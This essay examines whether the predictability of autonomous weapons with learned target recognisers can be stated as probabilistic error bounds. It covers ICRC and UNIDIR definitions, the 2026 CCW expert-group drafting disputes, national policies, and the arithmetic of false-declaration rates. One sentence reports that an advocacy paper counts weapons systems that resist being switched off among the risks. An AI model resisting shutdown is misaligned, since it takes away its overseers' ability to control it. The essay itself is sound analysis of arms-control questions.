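# Stating the Predictability of Learned Weapons as Probabilistic Bounds

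## What a probabilistic statement says and what it replaces

Some weapons find and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and a growing number of them recognise targets with software that learned from examples instead of following written rules. The maker of a rule-following weapon can describe what it will do with each kind of object, but nobody has such a description for learned software. One proposal is to give a probabilistic bound instead, a statement that the weapon makes at most a given number of errors, with a stated confidence, under stated conditions.

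The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes what happens after a person launches the weapon or switches it on. Sensors detect an object, software compares it with a general target profile, and a match triggers the attack. The user therefore does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. Most existing autonomous weapons follow simple rules. For example, an air defence system fires when an incoming object has a speed within a certain range and follows a certain trajectory. Some loitering munitions, a cross between a missile and a drone, wait in the air until they detect a radar with a particular signature, then fly into it.

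A learned target recogniser makes the comparison differently, usually with a neural network, which is a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Developers feed it labelled images (this is a tank, this is a lorry), and an automatic procedure changes the numbers until the network's outputs agree with the labels well enough. The developers then freeze the numbers and install the network. Some software keeps changing as it learns in the field, but a bound holds only for the frozen version that testers examined. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older and newer loitering munitions. The radar-seeking Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s had a simple tracking function and behaved predictably. The Russian Lancet, widely used in Ukraine, reportedly has AI-based autonomous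 targeting.

### Two descriptions of one weapon

Suppose two engineers describe the same weapon for the officer who will use it. One writes, "The weapon engages an object whose radar return and shape measurements fall within the limits in this table." The other writes, "Under the conditions listed below, the weapon identifies a civilian vehicle as a target in at most 2% of cases, with 95% confidence."

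The table of limits is a specified behaviour, meaning a written description of what the weapon does for each kind of input. To check the weapon against it, a tester presents one object just inside the limits and another just outside. If the weapon ignores the first or engages the second, that single instance proves a fault. The officer can also use the table to predict what the weapon will do before launching it. If a farm tractor's measurements fall within the limits, the weapon will engage tractors every time.

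The 2% statement is a probabilistic bound, an upper limit on how often the weapon makes false target declarations. A target declaration is the weapon's decision that an object is a target, and it is false if the object is a civilian vehicle. One false declaration does not disprove the statement, which allows for some, and it takes many trials to show that the limit is too low. The officer also cannot work out from the statement what will happen to the tractor.

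A weapon can meet its specification perfectly and still hit the wrong thing. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (Wood, 2024) gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which lock onto the strongest radio source in their field of search and generally cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. Fired where both are present, they "predictably misbehave". Wood blames the people who fired them there, since the missile did what it was designed to do. The user knows from the specification which objects the missile will attack, but has to find out separately how many civilian objects nearby fit that rule. A probabilistic bound gives the user an estimate of how often the weapon will attack civilian objects, but no rule for which objects it will attack.

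### Why nobody can write the table for a learned recogniser

The numbers fixed by training determine every output of a learned recogniser, so in one sense they describe it completely. But they relate pixel values to an output, and no reader could work out from them what the recogniser does with a tractor under a tarpaulin at dusk. Developers turn to learning because nobody has managed to specify, in measurable terms, what a tank looks like from every side and half behind a wall. They do have a requirement, "declare tanks and nothing else", but it gives only the wanted result, and an officer who reads it learns nothing about what the software does with tractors.

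Developers can check the network against examples with known answers. They run it on a few thousand labelled vehicles, count how many it gets wrong, and divide by the total. The resulting percentage replaces the table.

The count covers only the examples in the collection. The ICRC points out that testers cannot try every input in every circumstance or know what share of the possible outputs they have seen. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testing such systems during development, lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" among the problems with black-box software and AI components.

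*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues for predicting AI performance case by case, treats the missing specification as a general problem of present-day AI, because a general-purpose model has no single task to verify it against. A tank recogniser, by contrast, has one task, and a person standing next to a vehicle could usually tell whether it is a tank, so the recogniser's errors can at least be counted.

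### Where the probability comes from

A percentage may look out of place here, because a frozen network always gives the same output for the same image.

Suppose a test range has fifty civilian vehicles, with one fixed photograph of each, and the network gets only one photograph wrong, that of a flatbed lorry carrying pipes. Someone with the list of results knows what the network will do with each photograph, so no probability is involved. If a colleague then draws one of the photographs at random and lays it face down, the chance that the network gets it wrong is 2%, and that probability comes entirely from the random draw.

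The same thing in symbols: let *x* be a situation the weapon meets, and let *e*(*x*) equal 1 if the weapon makes a false declaration in it and 0 if it does not. For a frozen network *e* is a fixed function. The error rate is

*p* = P(*e*(*x*) = 1), with *x* drawn from the operating conditions,

that is, from the terrain, weather, targets, bystanders and duration for which someone claims the bound. The angle of approach and the noise in the sensor belong to *x* as well, which is why two passes over the same lorry can end differently. If the mix of situations changes, *p* changes too, although not one number in the network has moved.

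The 95% is a separate number, the confidence level, which is needed because testers cannot list every situation in a region and must take a sample. A lucky sample can make the network look better than it is. If testers repeated the whole test many times, the method would give a true bound 95% of the time. This does not mean that 95% of missions, or 95% of the weapons, stay within the limit.

Another percentage causes confusion because the network itself produces it. The ICRC gives the example of a self-driving car whose software labels an object "94% pedestrian" and asks what such a figure means for predictability. Taken alone, it means very little. The network computes the score from the image, and only a comparison with known answers can show whether 94% of objects with that score are pedestrians, or only 60%.

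An invented example helps to distinguish these figures. An operator sends an anti-armour loitering munition with a frozen recogniser over an area to search for tanks among civilian vehicles and to attack a tank when it finds one. The munition's response to each view of each lorry is already fixed, but the operator does not know which lorries will be on the road, from what side the munition will approach them, or how muddy they will be.

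### Predictability and reliability

Armed forces have long measured how often a rifle jams or a fuse fails, and they call the result reliability. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the ethicist Wallach (2016) told states meeting under the CCW that a definition of predictability had become necessary only because traditional standards of reliability no longer sufficed for machines with some ability to learn. He defined a weapon as predictable if, within the task limits of its design, the anticipated behaviour occurs and yields the intended result. He said that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that there are only degrees of predictability, which "in theory can be represented as a probability".

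That remark is an early form of the proposal, but Wallach did not make it to clear such weapons for use, and he ended by asking for a broad prohibition. He thought that only exhaustive testing could show whether a complex system will behave erratically, and that the testing must start over after each repaired software error or new feature. He thought a system that learns continually was impossible to retest. His objection about repairs also applies to the example munition, because a bound for one frozen version does not carry over to the next.

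The ICRC distinguished reliability from predictability more sharply in 2019, after a round-table with technical experts the year before. A working paper of the CCW GGE (2019), the group of governmental experts that meets under the convention, has the same text as the summary. The ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended, or in effect how often it fails. It defines predictability as knowledge of how the weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including the effects that follow. In the ICRC's narrow sense, predictability is knowledge of the process by which the weapon works, while in its broad sense it is knowledge of the outcome.

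A landmine that always detonates under a certain weight is highly reliable, and it is predictable in the narrow sense because everyone knows what sets it off, but it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The ICRC applies the same analysis to radar-seeking loitering munitions, whose user does not know which radar the munition will attack or whether civilians are near that radar. A learned recogniser removes the narrow kind of predictability too. The operator of the example munition does not know what combination of features leads to a declaration or which vehicle will present it.

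The ICRC treats probability as a limit on what testing can deliver. Nobody can test everything, so any assessment is an estimate, and "one can speak only in terms of probability". It adds that it may be hard to decide what level would suffice, and asks how anyone could be certain of having reached a level such as 99.9%.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in September 2020, pairs predictability with understandability. An AI system should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. An error rate helps people judge whether a system will do what they expect, but it doesn't explain the system's behaviour. UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), lists how to measure and enforce appropriate levels of predictability and understandability as an open problem. According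 to the summary in *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, the study's avenues for action include standardised metrics for grading predictability.

A year later Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that neither quality is static or universally measurable, because both depend on the surroundings and on how well the people involved understand the system. The call for metrics is still reasonable if every figure is stated with the conditions it depends on. A probabilistic bound can specify the surroundings, but it has no term for the operator's understanding.

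### Whether a known rate is a kind of predictability

Those who count a known error rate as predictability can start from Wallach's point that certainty was never available for any weapon. If a 2% bound on false declarations holds, an army whose weapons encounter a thousand civilian vehicles can expect no more than about twenty false declarations, and it can plan around that number or reject it. Spazian and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that the certainty of some failure may itself be a basis for anticipating harm, even if nobody knows when or how it will happen. Wood adds that opacity alone does not make a system unreliable; soldiers depend on combat dogs, whose minds nobody can read.

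In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study unrelated to weapons, one participant defended probabilistic systems by saying he would rather follow the weather forecast than someone's guess about tomorrow. The study also finds that this attitude requires the surrounding organisation to accept success measured over a distribution of cases.

One objection is that a failure rate measures only reliability. The ICRC defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, which closely matches the 2% statement. Its definition of predictability concerns how a system will behave in the given circumstances, and a commander who must apply the law to an attack has to foresee the consequences of that attack. In a release on a 2021 study of data problems in autonomous systems, UNIDIR described the systems' failures as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A bound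 can limit how often failures are expected, but it doesn't help the operator know which engagement will go wrong.

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, understand predictability even more broadly, as how far one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. If the example munition correctly declares a tank that has stopped beside a full bus, the bound still holds because no false declaration has occurred, yet the operator did not foresee the result.

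In the advocacy paper *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue that testing does not ensure predictability, because nobody understands the systems' inner workings and nobody can measure what they do not know to look for. Several of the dangers they list, such as systems that adapt by themselves or resist being switched off, have little bearing on a frozen recogniser that only sorts images. Their warning that accuracy falls once the data no longer match the situation does apply.

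*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* compares six imaginary AI systems that drive cars, each with an average performance of 62.5% over roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. A simple formula can predict system A's performance from how winding the road is, and B's from how foggy it is. For C and D, the formula needs both. Predicting E and F would take much more complicated functions, if their failures have a pattern at all. A passenger setting out on a foggy evening can use B's record to decide whether to go, but may learn nothing from F's record beyond its average.

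The same applies to a bound for a weapon. A single figure of 2% is compatible with false declarations that cluster in conditions an operator can recognise before launch, such as towns at night, and with errors spread evenly across all conditions. In the first case, separate rates for those conditions let the operator keep the munition away from them, which is predictability by any definition. In the second, subdividing gains nothing and the sceptics have the stronger argument, because the operator knows only a rate.

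### The lawyers who receive the statement

Legal reviewers read such a description, as do engineers and commanders. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to conduct a legal review, which determines whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The review must consider, among other rules, the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective and weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Wood explains that if a weapon is significantly unreliable or unpredictable, it is hard to see how anyone could direct it as the rule demands. A reviewer who has a specification can compare what the weapon will engage with the law, but one who has only a bound must first argue what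 an error rate proves, because Article 36 prescribes no method of testing and no acceptable rate.

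## What states and armed forces ask for

Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate, so a reviewer might look for one in other rules that states have written or proposed. The most detailed proposals come from the CCW's group of governmental experts, which met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible new instrument on autonomous weapons. Its members were still arguing in the last week about whether weapons should have to be "predictable" and how predictable would be enough.

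### How the wording changed

The group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and kept revising. One early version included a call for states to ensure that the effects of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use".

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December 2025, does not use those four adjectives. Under this draft, states should instead ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon can "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A separate, stricter paragraph prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the extent that international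 humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, requires in the given situation.

The new wording suits a probabilistic bound in one respect, because the limits in the draft let a commander turn an error rate into a small number of errors that he can anticipate. A 2% bound on the example munition allows for about 20 false declarations among 1,000 civilian vehicles. If the commander confines the search to a stretch of road with only 50, the expected number falls to one at most, even though the recogniser is no better than before.

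In another respect, a bound can't fully satisfy the wording, because the wording concerns effects. The 2% covers only false declarations, and a false declaration on an empty lorry has very different effects from one on a full bus. To anticipate the effects, the commander also needs to know what the warhead does and who is likely to be nearby.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports on an online consultation that the chair held for observers on 28 January 2026. At the meeting, Human Rights Watch asked for earlier wording to be restored, arguing that human control over the use of force is meaningful only if the effects are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the user. It also asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control. By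 this standard, a probabilistic bound would be useful evidence that a weapon's effects are reliable, but it would not show that they are explainable.

### The argument of September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Speech-recognition software produced the unofficial United Nations (2026) transcripts, so individual words in them may be wrong. By the afternoon of 2 September, the draft again contained "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable", now in paragraph 40(c), among the measures that states should take so that a weapon's capabilities and limitations are understood.

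Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama supported the wording. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of such weapons than most states, called the paragraph "ordinary common sense", because anyone who uses a weapon responsibly wants to know that it is reliable and predictable.

Other states could accept the words only with a qualifying adverb. France had proposed "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Japan and Singapore agreed. Singapore mentioned that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the paragraph required. The United Kingdom wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable" and "anticipated" before "effects". Australia gave the fullest reason. Its delegate said the terms were difficult to use because they have separate technical meanings, and that what mattered was that a system be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment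 and keep its functioning and effects within the law. On this view, "adequate" means adequate for a particular decision by a particular person, so an error rate that is adequate for one attack could be inadequate for another.

The British delegate added that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms, but none has a distinct legal meaning. If she is right, a reviewer cannot reject a weapon simply because it is not "predictable", and has to rely on existing legal rules instead. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security said that humanitarian law does not list predictability as a separate requirement, but that the duties to take precautions and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage both presume that an attacker can foresee the effects of an attack. The speaker accepted that the meaning of the terms was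 uncertain and suggested moving their substance into other paragraphs. Predictability was already present in paragraph 32, which prohibits the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, and reliability was already present in the paragraphs on testing and on bias in data.

This reading helps anyone who wants to present a bound to lawyers. They could offer it as evidence of how much civilian harm an attacker should have expected, without having to show that the weapon counts as "predictable".

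On Thursday morning the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not consider the terms agreed terms of humanitarian law or think they had a shared interpretation, but he kept most of them because many other delegations cared about them. He had deleted an earlier paragraph, so 40(c) became 39(c). In 39(c) he added "adequately" before "reliable", moved "predictable" to the second half of the sentence, and removed "explainable". He also changed the opening, under which states would have ensured that people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects. Because that is hard to ensure, states would now ensure only that these can be understood. A manufacturer that publishes a clear bound with its conditions could claim to have met this weaker duty even if the operator never reads it.

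The dispute continued after the revision, and that afternoon the United States said it would prefer to delete 39(c) (United Nations, 2026, transcript). It was willing to work with the concepts but expected this to take "quite a bit more work", and it wanted 39(c) and the two paragraphs after it tied to the purpose of complying with humanitarian law. Israel supported deletion and objected above all to "traceable". Israel said it was unclear what precise standards the terms establish or how they relate to the law.

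Türkiye complained that the new sentence no longer qualified "predictable". Its delegate said that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and that the sentence could be read as requiring a guarantee nobody can give for any complex system, including human operators. Pakistan, which defended the words, replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability either and was open to qualifiers. But it said people must be able to predict a system's behaviour to anticipate its effects. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law, for instance when assessing collateral damage, without being able to predict the system's effects. Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Panama and Peru also wanted to keep the concepts in some form.

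The strongest critics and the strongest defenders agreed that certainty was not required. This removes the simplest objection to a probabilistic statement, that it admits the weapon will sometimes fail. But they still have to decide how many failures to accept, and no delegate proposed a figure on the afternoons of 2 and 3 September.

A speaker for Nottingham University came closest to describing a probabilistic bound. She said it was unclear what standard "adequately reliable" set, and she offered definitions. She defined reliability as the "probability of correct function" of the weapon and its anticipated effects, and predictability as being able to reliably anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". A bound fits the definition of reliability almost exactly. It fits the definition of predictability only if its stated conditions include all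 the foreseeable ones, and a maker who writes the conditions has an incentive to leave out the difficult ones. The chair asked whether anyone had "a magic solution" to the dispute over 39(c). No one did, and the chair moved on to the next paragraph.

### Realistic or representative

During the same two days, states had a smaller dispute over testing, which also matters for a bound. The December draft had asked for testing and evaluation "including realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments. By Wednesday, paragraph 40(a) no longer included the word "realistic". Australia and Mexico wanted it back, and Mexico said that tests had to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

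The ICRC had suggested wording about representativeness instead, which Singapore and Panama supported and Mexico could also accept. The speaker for Utrecht University worried that another deletion, of "variable" before "environments", would allow tests in a narrow range of settings that do not match the weapon's actual use. The university proposed "representative and anticipated operational environments". The United Kingdom wondered whether states needed simulations if they could establish the anticipated performance in some other way, and Spain would have accepted wording that said only that states should test. The next day, Russia proposed "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments".

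A simulation is realistic if each scene resembles a real one, with believable mud, shadows and sensor noise, while a set of tests is representative if its mix of scenes matches the mix the weapon will meet. A tester could simulate every scene faithfully and still include nine country roads for each town street, when the munition will spend half its time over towns. A bound computed from those tests would be correct for the tested mix but not for the mix in use. Representative tests therefore matter most for a bound. Realism also matters, because a recogniser may behave differently on scenes that look slightly artificial, and neither property makes up for the lack of the other.

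Delegates also disagreed about how to handle changes to a weapon. Under the December draft, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The United Kingdom preferred "material" as a more familiar standard in legal reviews, and the chair adopted it in related paragraphs. The United States said it could not accept the subparagraph, and Russia wanted to delete it. Each retrained version of the example munition needs a new bound, but without a duty to review modifications, nobody outside the developer would have to check whether the new version confuses tractors with tanks.

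### What the group adopted

The last day ran past its scheduled end. The chair asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late while formally keeping the same date, and the group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP dispatch, dated the agreement to Saturday and put the number of countries at nearly 130. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

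The paragraph on legal reviews was number 39 on Wednesday, 38 on Thursday and 37 by Friday afternoon, so the numbers can mislead anyone comparing the drafts. A week later, the chair described the outcome to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that a range of measures to reduce risk rests on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". His summary contains neither "predictable" nor "reliable", and it does not make clear whether subparagraph (c) remained in the text after the last night. Austria regretted that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought in changes at the last minute.

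The text has little legal weight in any case. Shortly before its adoption, Türkiye stated, according to the United Nations transcript of Friday's session, that the elements create no new legal obligations and that each "must" applies to a state only as far as that state's existing obligations go. It accepted the text "as a technical reference". Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it also did not accept that the text indirectly binds it to Article 36. Other states may give the text more weight, but a reviewer could not cite it against a state that accepted it on those terms.

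The group recommended that the Review Conference, which takes place every five years, endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The conference instead ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for a group of experts to develop an instrument and make recommendations on its legal nature. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument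 was "still open".

### The ICRC's call for a prohibition

The ICRC regretted the outcome. Anews reported the same day that the ICRC had urged states to adopt a binding instrument prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricting all others. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) had already named the prohibition in paragraph 32 as one of the elements that states had to retain.

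Whether the example munition would fall under such a ban depends on what "unpredictable" means. In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". If this standard applies to each of the recogniser's decisions, no learned recogniser could meet it, whatever its error rate, because nobody can explain why it identified a given vehicle as a target. If it applies to the effects of an attack as a whole, the munition might meet it in some places. An operator who knows that the munition rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks, and who sends it over open country where few civilians drive, can predict the effects quite well. He can also partly explain them by saying that the munition looks for tanks and that tanks were present. He could do neither over a crowded town at night.

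The ICRC's 2019 definitions support the second reading, since predictability in their broad sense concerns outcomes in given circumstances. But under that reading the ban applies more to uses of a weapon than to the weapon itself, so a single bound covering several kinds of terrain would be of little help in applying the ban.

### What armed forces require of themselves

National policies might supply the missing number, since a defence ministry can set a standard without persuading 127 other countries. The best known is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. It aims partly to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. Weapons must undergo realistic testing to ensure that they "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries",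 and the testing should match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request input from the operator. After changes to the system, testers must check that its critical safety features still work.

This is the closest of the official texts to stating a bound, because it refers to the probability of failure. But it gives no figure, and an instruction to minimise a probability is different from a limit on it. A munition with a false declaration rate of 2% would violate the instruction if the developer could easily have reached 0.5%, while one with a rate of 10% might comply if nobody knew how to do better. A 2% limit would allow the first munition and rule out the second.

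The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, include "reliable" and "traceable", which are among the terms that the United States preferred to remove in Geneva. The two positions are compatible because a ministry can decide what its own principles require, whereas other states could hold it to their reading of an international text.

The reliability principle in the United Kingdom's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires AI-enabled systems to perform as expected, "within acceptable performance parameters". The Ministry of Defence must keep reviewing and testing those parameters, particularly when systems learn or enter new contexts. NATO allies agreed to a similar principle in their 2021 AI strategy. They will give AI applications "explicit, well-defined use cases" and test the applications' safety, security and robustness within those cases throughout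 the system's life.

None of the three sets a numerical limit, but they leave room for one in different places. The British text's parameters need numerical values, which it leaves to whoever is responsible for the system. NATO's text contains no term for acceptable performance, but its well-defined use cases resemble the stated operating conditions of a bound. Armed forces already write numbers into the requirements for individual weapons, such as a minimum hit probability or a maximum dud rate, and a limit on false declarations could go into the same documents. A treaty could also contain such a limit, just as some older weapons treaties limit failure rates.

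### What "adequately" leaves to be decided

Suppose a state offers the bound of 2% with 95% confidence to show that operators of the example munition can "adequately" anticipate its effects. To judge whether the bound shows this, someone has to settle several questions that the word "adequately" leaves open.

A requirement that the error rate stay below 2% also needs a confidence level, which is easier to overlook. If twenty weapons each pass with a bound at 95% confidence, one of the twenty bounds may well be false. A state that expects to field many such weapons could reasonably demand 99%, which takes more testing for the same limit. Somebody also has to decide whether the bound must hold separately for towns and for open country, or only on average. The error rate alone does not show how many civilian vehicles the munition will meet. In an empty desert, a recogniser with a 10% error rate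 may harm nobody, while in a city a 2% rate could mean a steady series of attacks on buses and vans.

The best argument against a universal number is that the predictability a weapon needs depends on the circumstances. The December draft requires that weapons' effects can be anticipated and limited "in the circumstances of their use", and a figure strict enough for cities would rule out weapons that are acceptable at sea. Australia's test avoids this problem by requiring a weapon to be predictable enough to inform a human decision, which lets the requirement vary with the decision.

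The objection to it is a question that the United Arab Emirates, Israel and the speaker from Nottingham all raised in different words: what is the standard? Without one, two states could test the same munition, obtain the same bound, and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. A state acting in bad faith could run the test and then call any result adequate, because the Geneva wording does not oblige it to name an acceptable error rate beforehand.

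## Defining the error and the conditions it is counted in

An error rate of 2% means little without stating what it is a percentage of and the conditions it was measured in, so two states that agreed on an acceptable rate could still reach different verdicts on the example munition. Before the test, the maker has to settle which event counts as an error, what number to divide the errors by, and in which conditions to count them. These choices can change the published figure severalfold even when the weapon stays the same.

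### From one vehicle to a whole search

Suppose the munition's actual rate is below the 2% bound, and it makes a false declaration in 1% of its encounters with civilian vehicles. The operator launches it over an area with many vehicles, and he wants to know the chance that something will go wrong during the whole search. If errors on different vehicles are independent, the munition gets past one vehicle without an error with probability 0.99, past two with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. For an error rate *p* and *n* vehicles, the chance of at least one false declaration is

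1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 20 civilian vehicles in the area, the chance is 18%. With 100, it is 63%.

An officer who has just received a declaration wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which depends on how many tanks and civilian vehicles are in the search area. Suppose there are two tanks and the munition detects a tank 90% of the time, so a search produces 1.8 correct declarations on average. Among 20 civilian vehicles it also produces 0.2 false ones on average, so 10% of all declarations are false. Among 100 civilian vehicles it produces one false declaration on average, and 36% are false. If there are no tanks, every declaration is false, however good the recogniser.

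The Patriot air defence system's error rate in Iraq in 2003 depends on whether errors are counted per observation or per engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. In two other incidents it fired on coalition aircraft, and three crew members died. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units, so the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions and noted that, with so many, even very unlikely failures could lead to friendly fire. Two errors in several million observations is an excellent record, but two of the system's eleven engagements were against its own side.

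The rate per vehicle also depends on a threshold in the software. The recogniser declares a target when its score for an object exceeds this threshold, so lowering it finds more tanks but also mistakes more lorries for tanks. On the curve that Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) chose for their examples in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, a munition that reports half of the real targets also reports 1% of the false ones, while one set to report 90% of the real targets reports about 8% of the false ones. If a maker quotes the false declaration rate from a high threshold and the detection rate from a low one, the weapon can't achieve both at any single threshold.

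Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change in flight. In their solution without a limit on false attacks, the munition becomes less selective towards the end of its search, which they call a "go for broke" tactic. Such a weapon has no single error rate per vehicle, because the rate depends on how long it has been flying. In their example, varying the threshold improved the chance of attacking a real target by at most 3.4%, so a maker who keeps the threshold fixed loses little performance and can state a much simpler bound.

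### Counting by area

Engineers who study munitions that search large areas usually count false attacks per square kilometre. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) defines the false target attack rate as the density of objects that the recogniser could mistake for targets, such as vehicles of similar size and shape, multiplied by the probability that the munition attacks such an object when it meets one.

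Call the rate *a* and the searched area *A*. To find the chance of a false attack, divide the area into *n* strips, so narrow that a strip almost never holds more than one confusable object. The chance of a false attack in one strip is *aA*/*n*, and the chance that none happens in any strip is (1 − *aA*/*n*)ⁿ. As the strips become narrower, this approaches exp(−*aA*), so the chance of at least one false attack is

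1 − exp(−*aA*).

Jacques gets the same result from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for objects scattered independently over an area. If the example munition searches 20 square kilometres with one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, *a* is 0.01 and *aA* is 0.2, which gives 18%. With five vehicles per square kilometre, *aA* is 1, which gives 63%. Both percentages agree with the figures for 20 and 100 vehicles.

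Jacques wanted to know whether the munition would last long enough to find its target, since it destroys itself in its first attack. Suppose there is one target, equally likely to be anywhere in the area. If the munition has to search *x* square kilometres to get there, it arrives only if it has made no false attack on the way, which has probability exp(−*ax*). The average over all positions from 0 to *A* is

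(1/*A*) ∫ exp(−*ax*) d*x* = (1 − exp(−*aA*)) / (*aA*).

For the example munition this is 91% in the sparse area and 63% in the busy one. Jacques calculates that a munition searching 50 square kilometres for a single target begins to fail much more often once the false attack rate exceeds 0.01 per square kilometre, or one per 100 square kilometres. Armed forces therefore have their own reason to keep the rate low.

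A search can also end when the munition attacks the real target, after which it can't attack anything else. With one tank in the area and 90% detection, the formula of Kish and colleagues puts the chance of a false attack at 10% in the sparse area and 39% in the busy one, compared with 18% and 63% under the simpler formula. The higher figures apply if the tank has already left, so an operator who uses the lower ones is relying on intelligence that the tank is still there, as well as on the recogniser.

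Jacques uses α for the false target attack rate, whereas Kish and colleagues use it for the density of false targets. If a munition attacks 1% of the false targets it meets, the density is a hundred times the attack rate.

The following figures are for the example munition with an error rate of 1% per vehicle, assuming it covers four square kilometres a minute, the minimum the US Air Force asked of a search munition in the late 1990s. The last row also assumes two tanks and a munition that records its declarations and flies on.

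| Unit | 20 vehicles in 20 km² | 100 vehicles in 20 km² |
|---|---|---|
| False declarations per civilian vehicle | 1% | 1% |
| False declarations per km² | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| False declarations per hour of searching | 2.4 | 12 |
| Chance of at least one in a search | 18% | 63% |
| Share of declarations that are false | 10% | 36% |

The hourly figure would suit a weapon that guards a fixed site for weeks. It looks alarming here because an hour is much longer than the example munition's five-minute search. For this munition, the rate per vehicle is the best measure to test because it is a property of the recogniser and changes least from place to place. The chance per search is the best figure to give an operator, together with the number of vehicles it assumes.

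All five rows also depend on which objects the testers treat as false targets. The Air Force defined these for the powered version of LOCAAS, a small munition designed to search for vehicles and missile launchers by itself. The programme's *Supplemental Information Annex* defines a false target as any object outside the test's target set, whether a rock, a bus or a military vehicle that would be a target on another mission. A declaration counts only if the munition makes it at the distance at which it would commit to an attack, so a mistake that it corrects while approaching does not count. Testers divide false declarations by the area searched and correct declarations by the number of opportunities.

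That definition suits an air force that wants to know how many munitions it will waste, because a munition is wasted whether it hits a rock or a bus. It is less useful to someone concerned about harm to civilian vehicles. Jacques's remedy is a larger confusion matrix, a table of how often the recogniser classifies each kind of object as each kind of target. With separate columns for several kinds of non-target, an analyst can estimate that harm separately.

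### When errors come together

The formulas for a whole search assume that an error on one vehicle does not make an error on the next more likely. Jacques shows why this often fails. In his example, 60% of the non-targets are of a kind that the munition falsely attacks 5% of the time, 10% are of a kind it attacks 10% of the time, and 30% are of a kind it attacks 20% of the time, for an average of 10%. But an object that one munition has already mistaken for a target is probably of a confusing kind, so a second munition has a 14.5% chance of making the same mistake.

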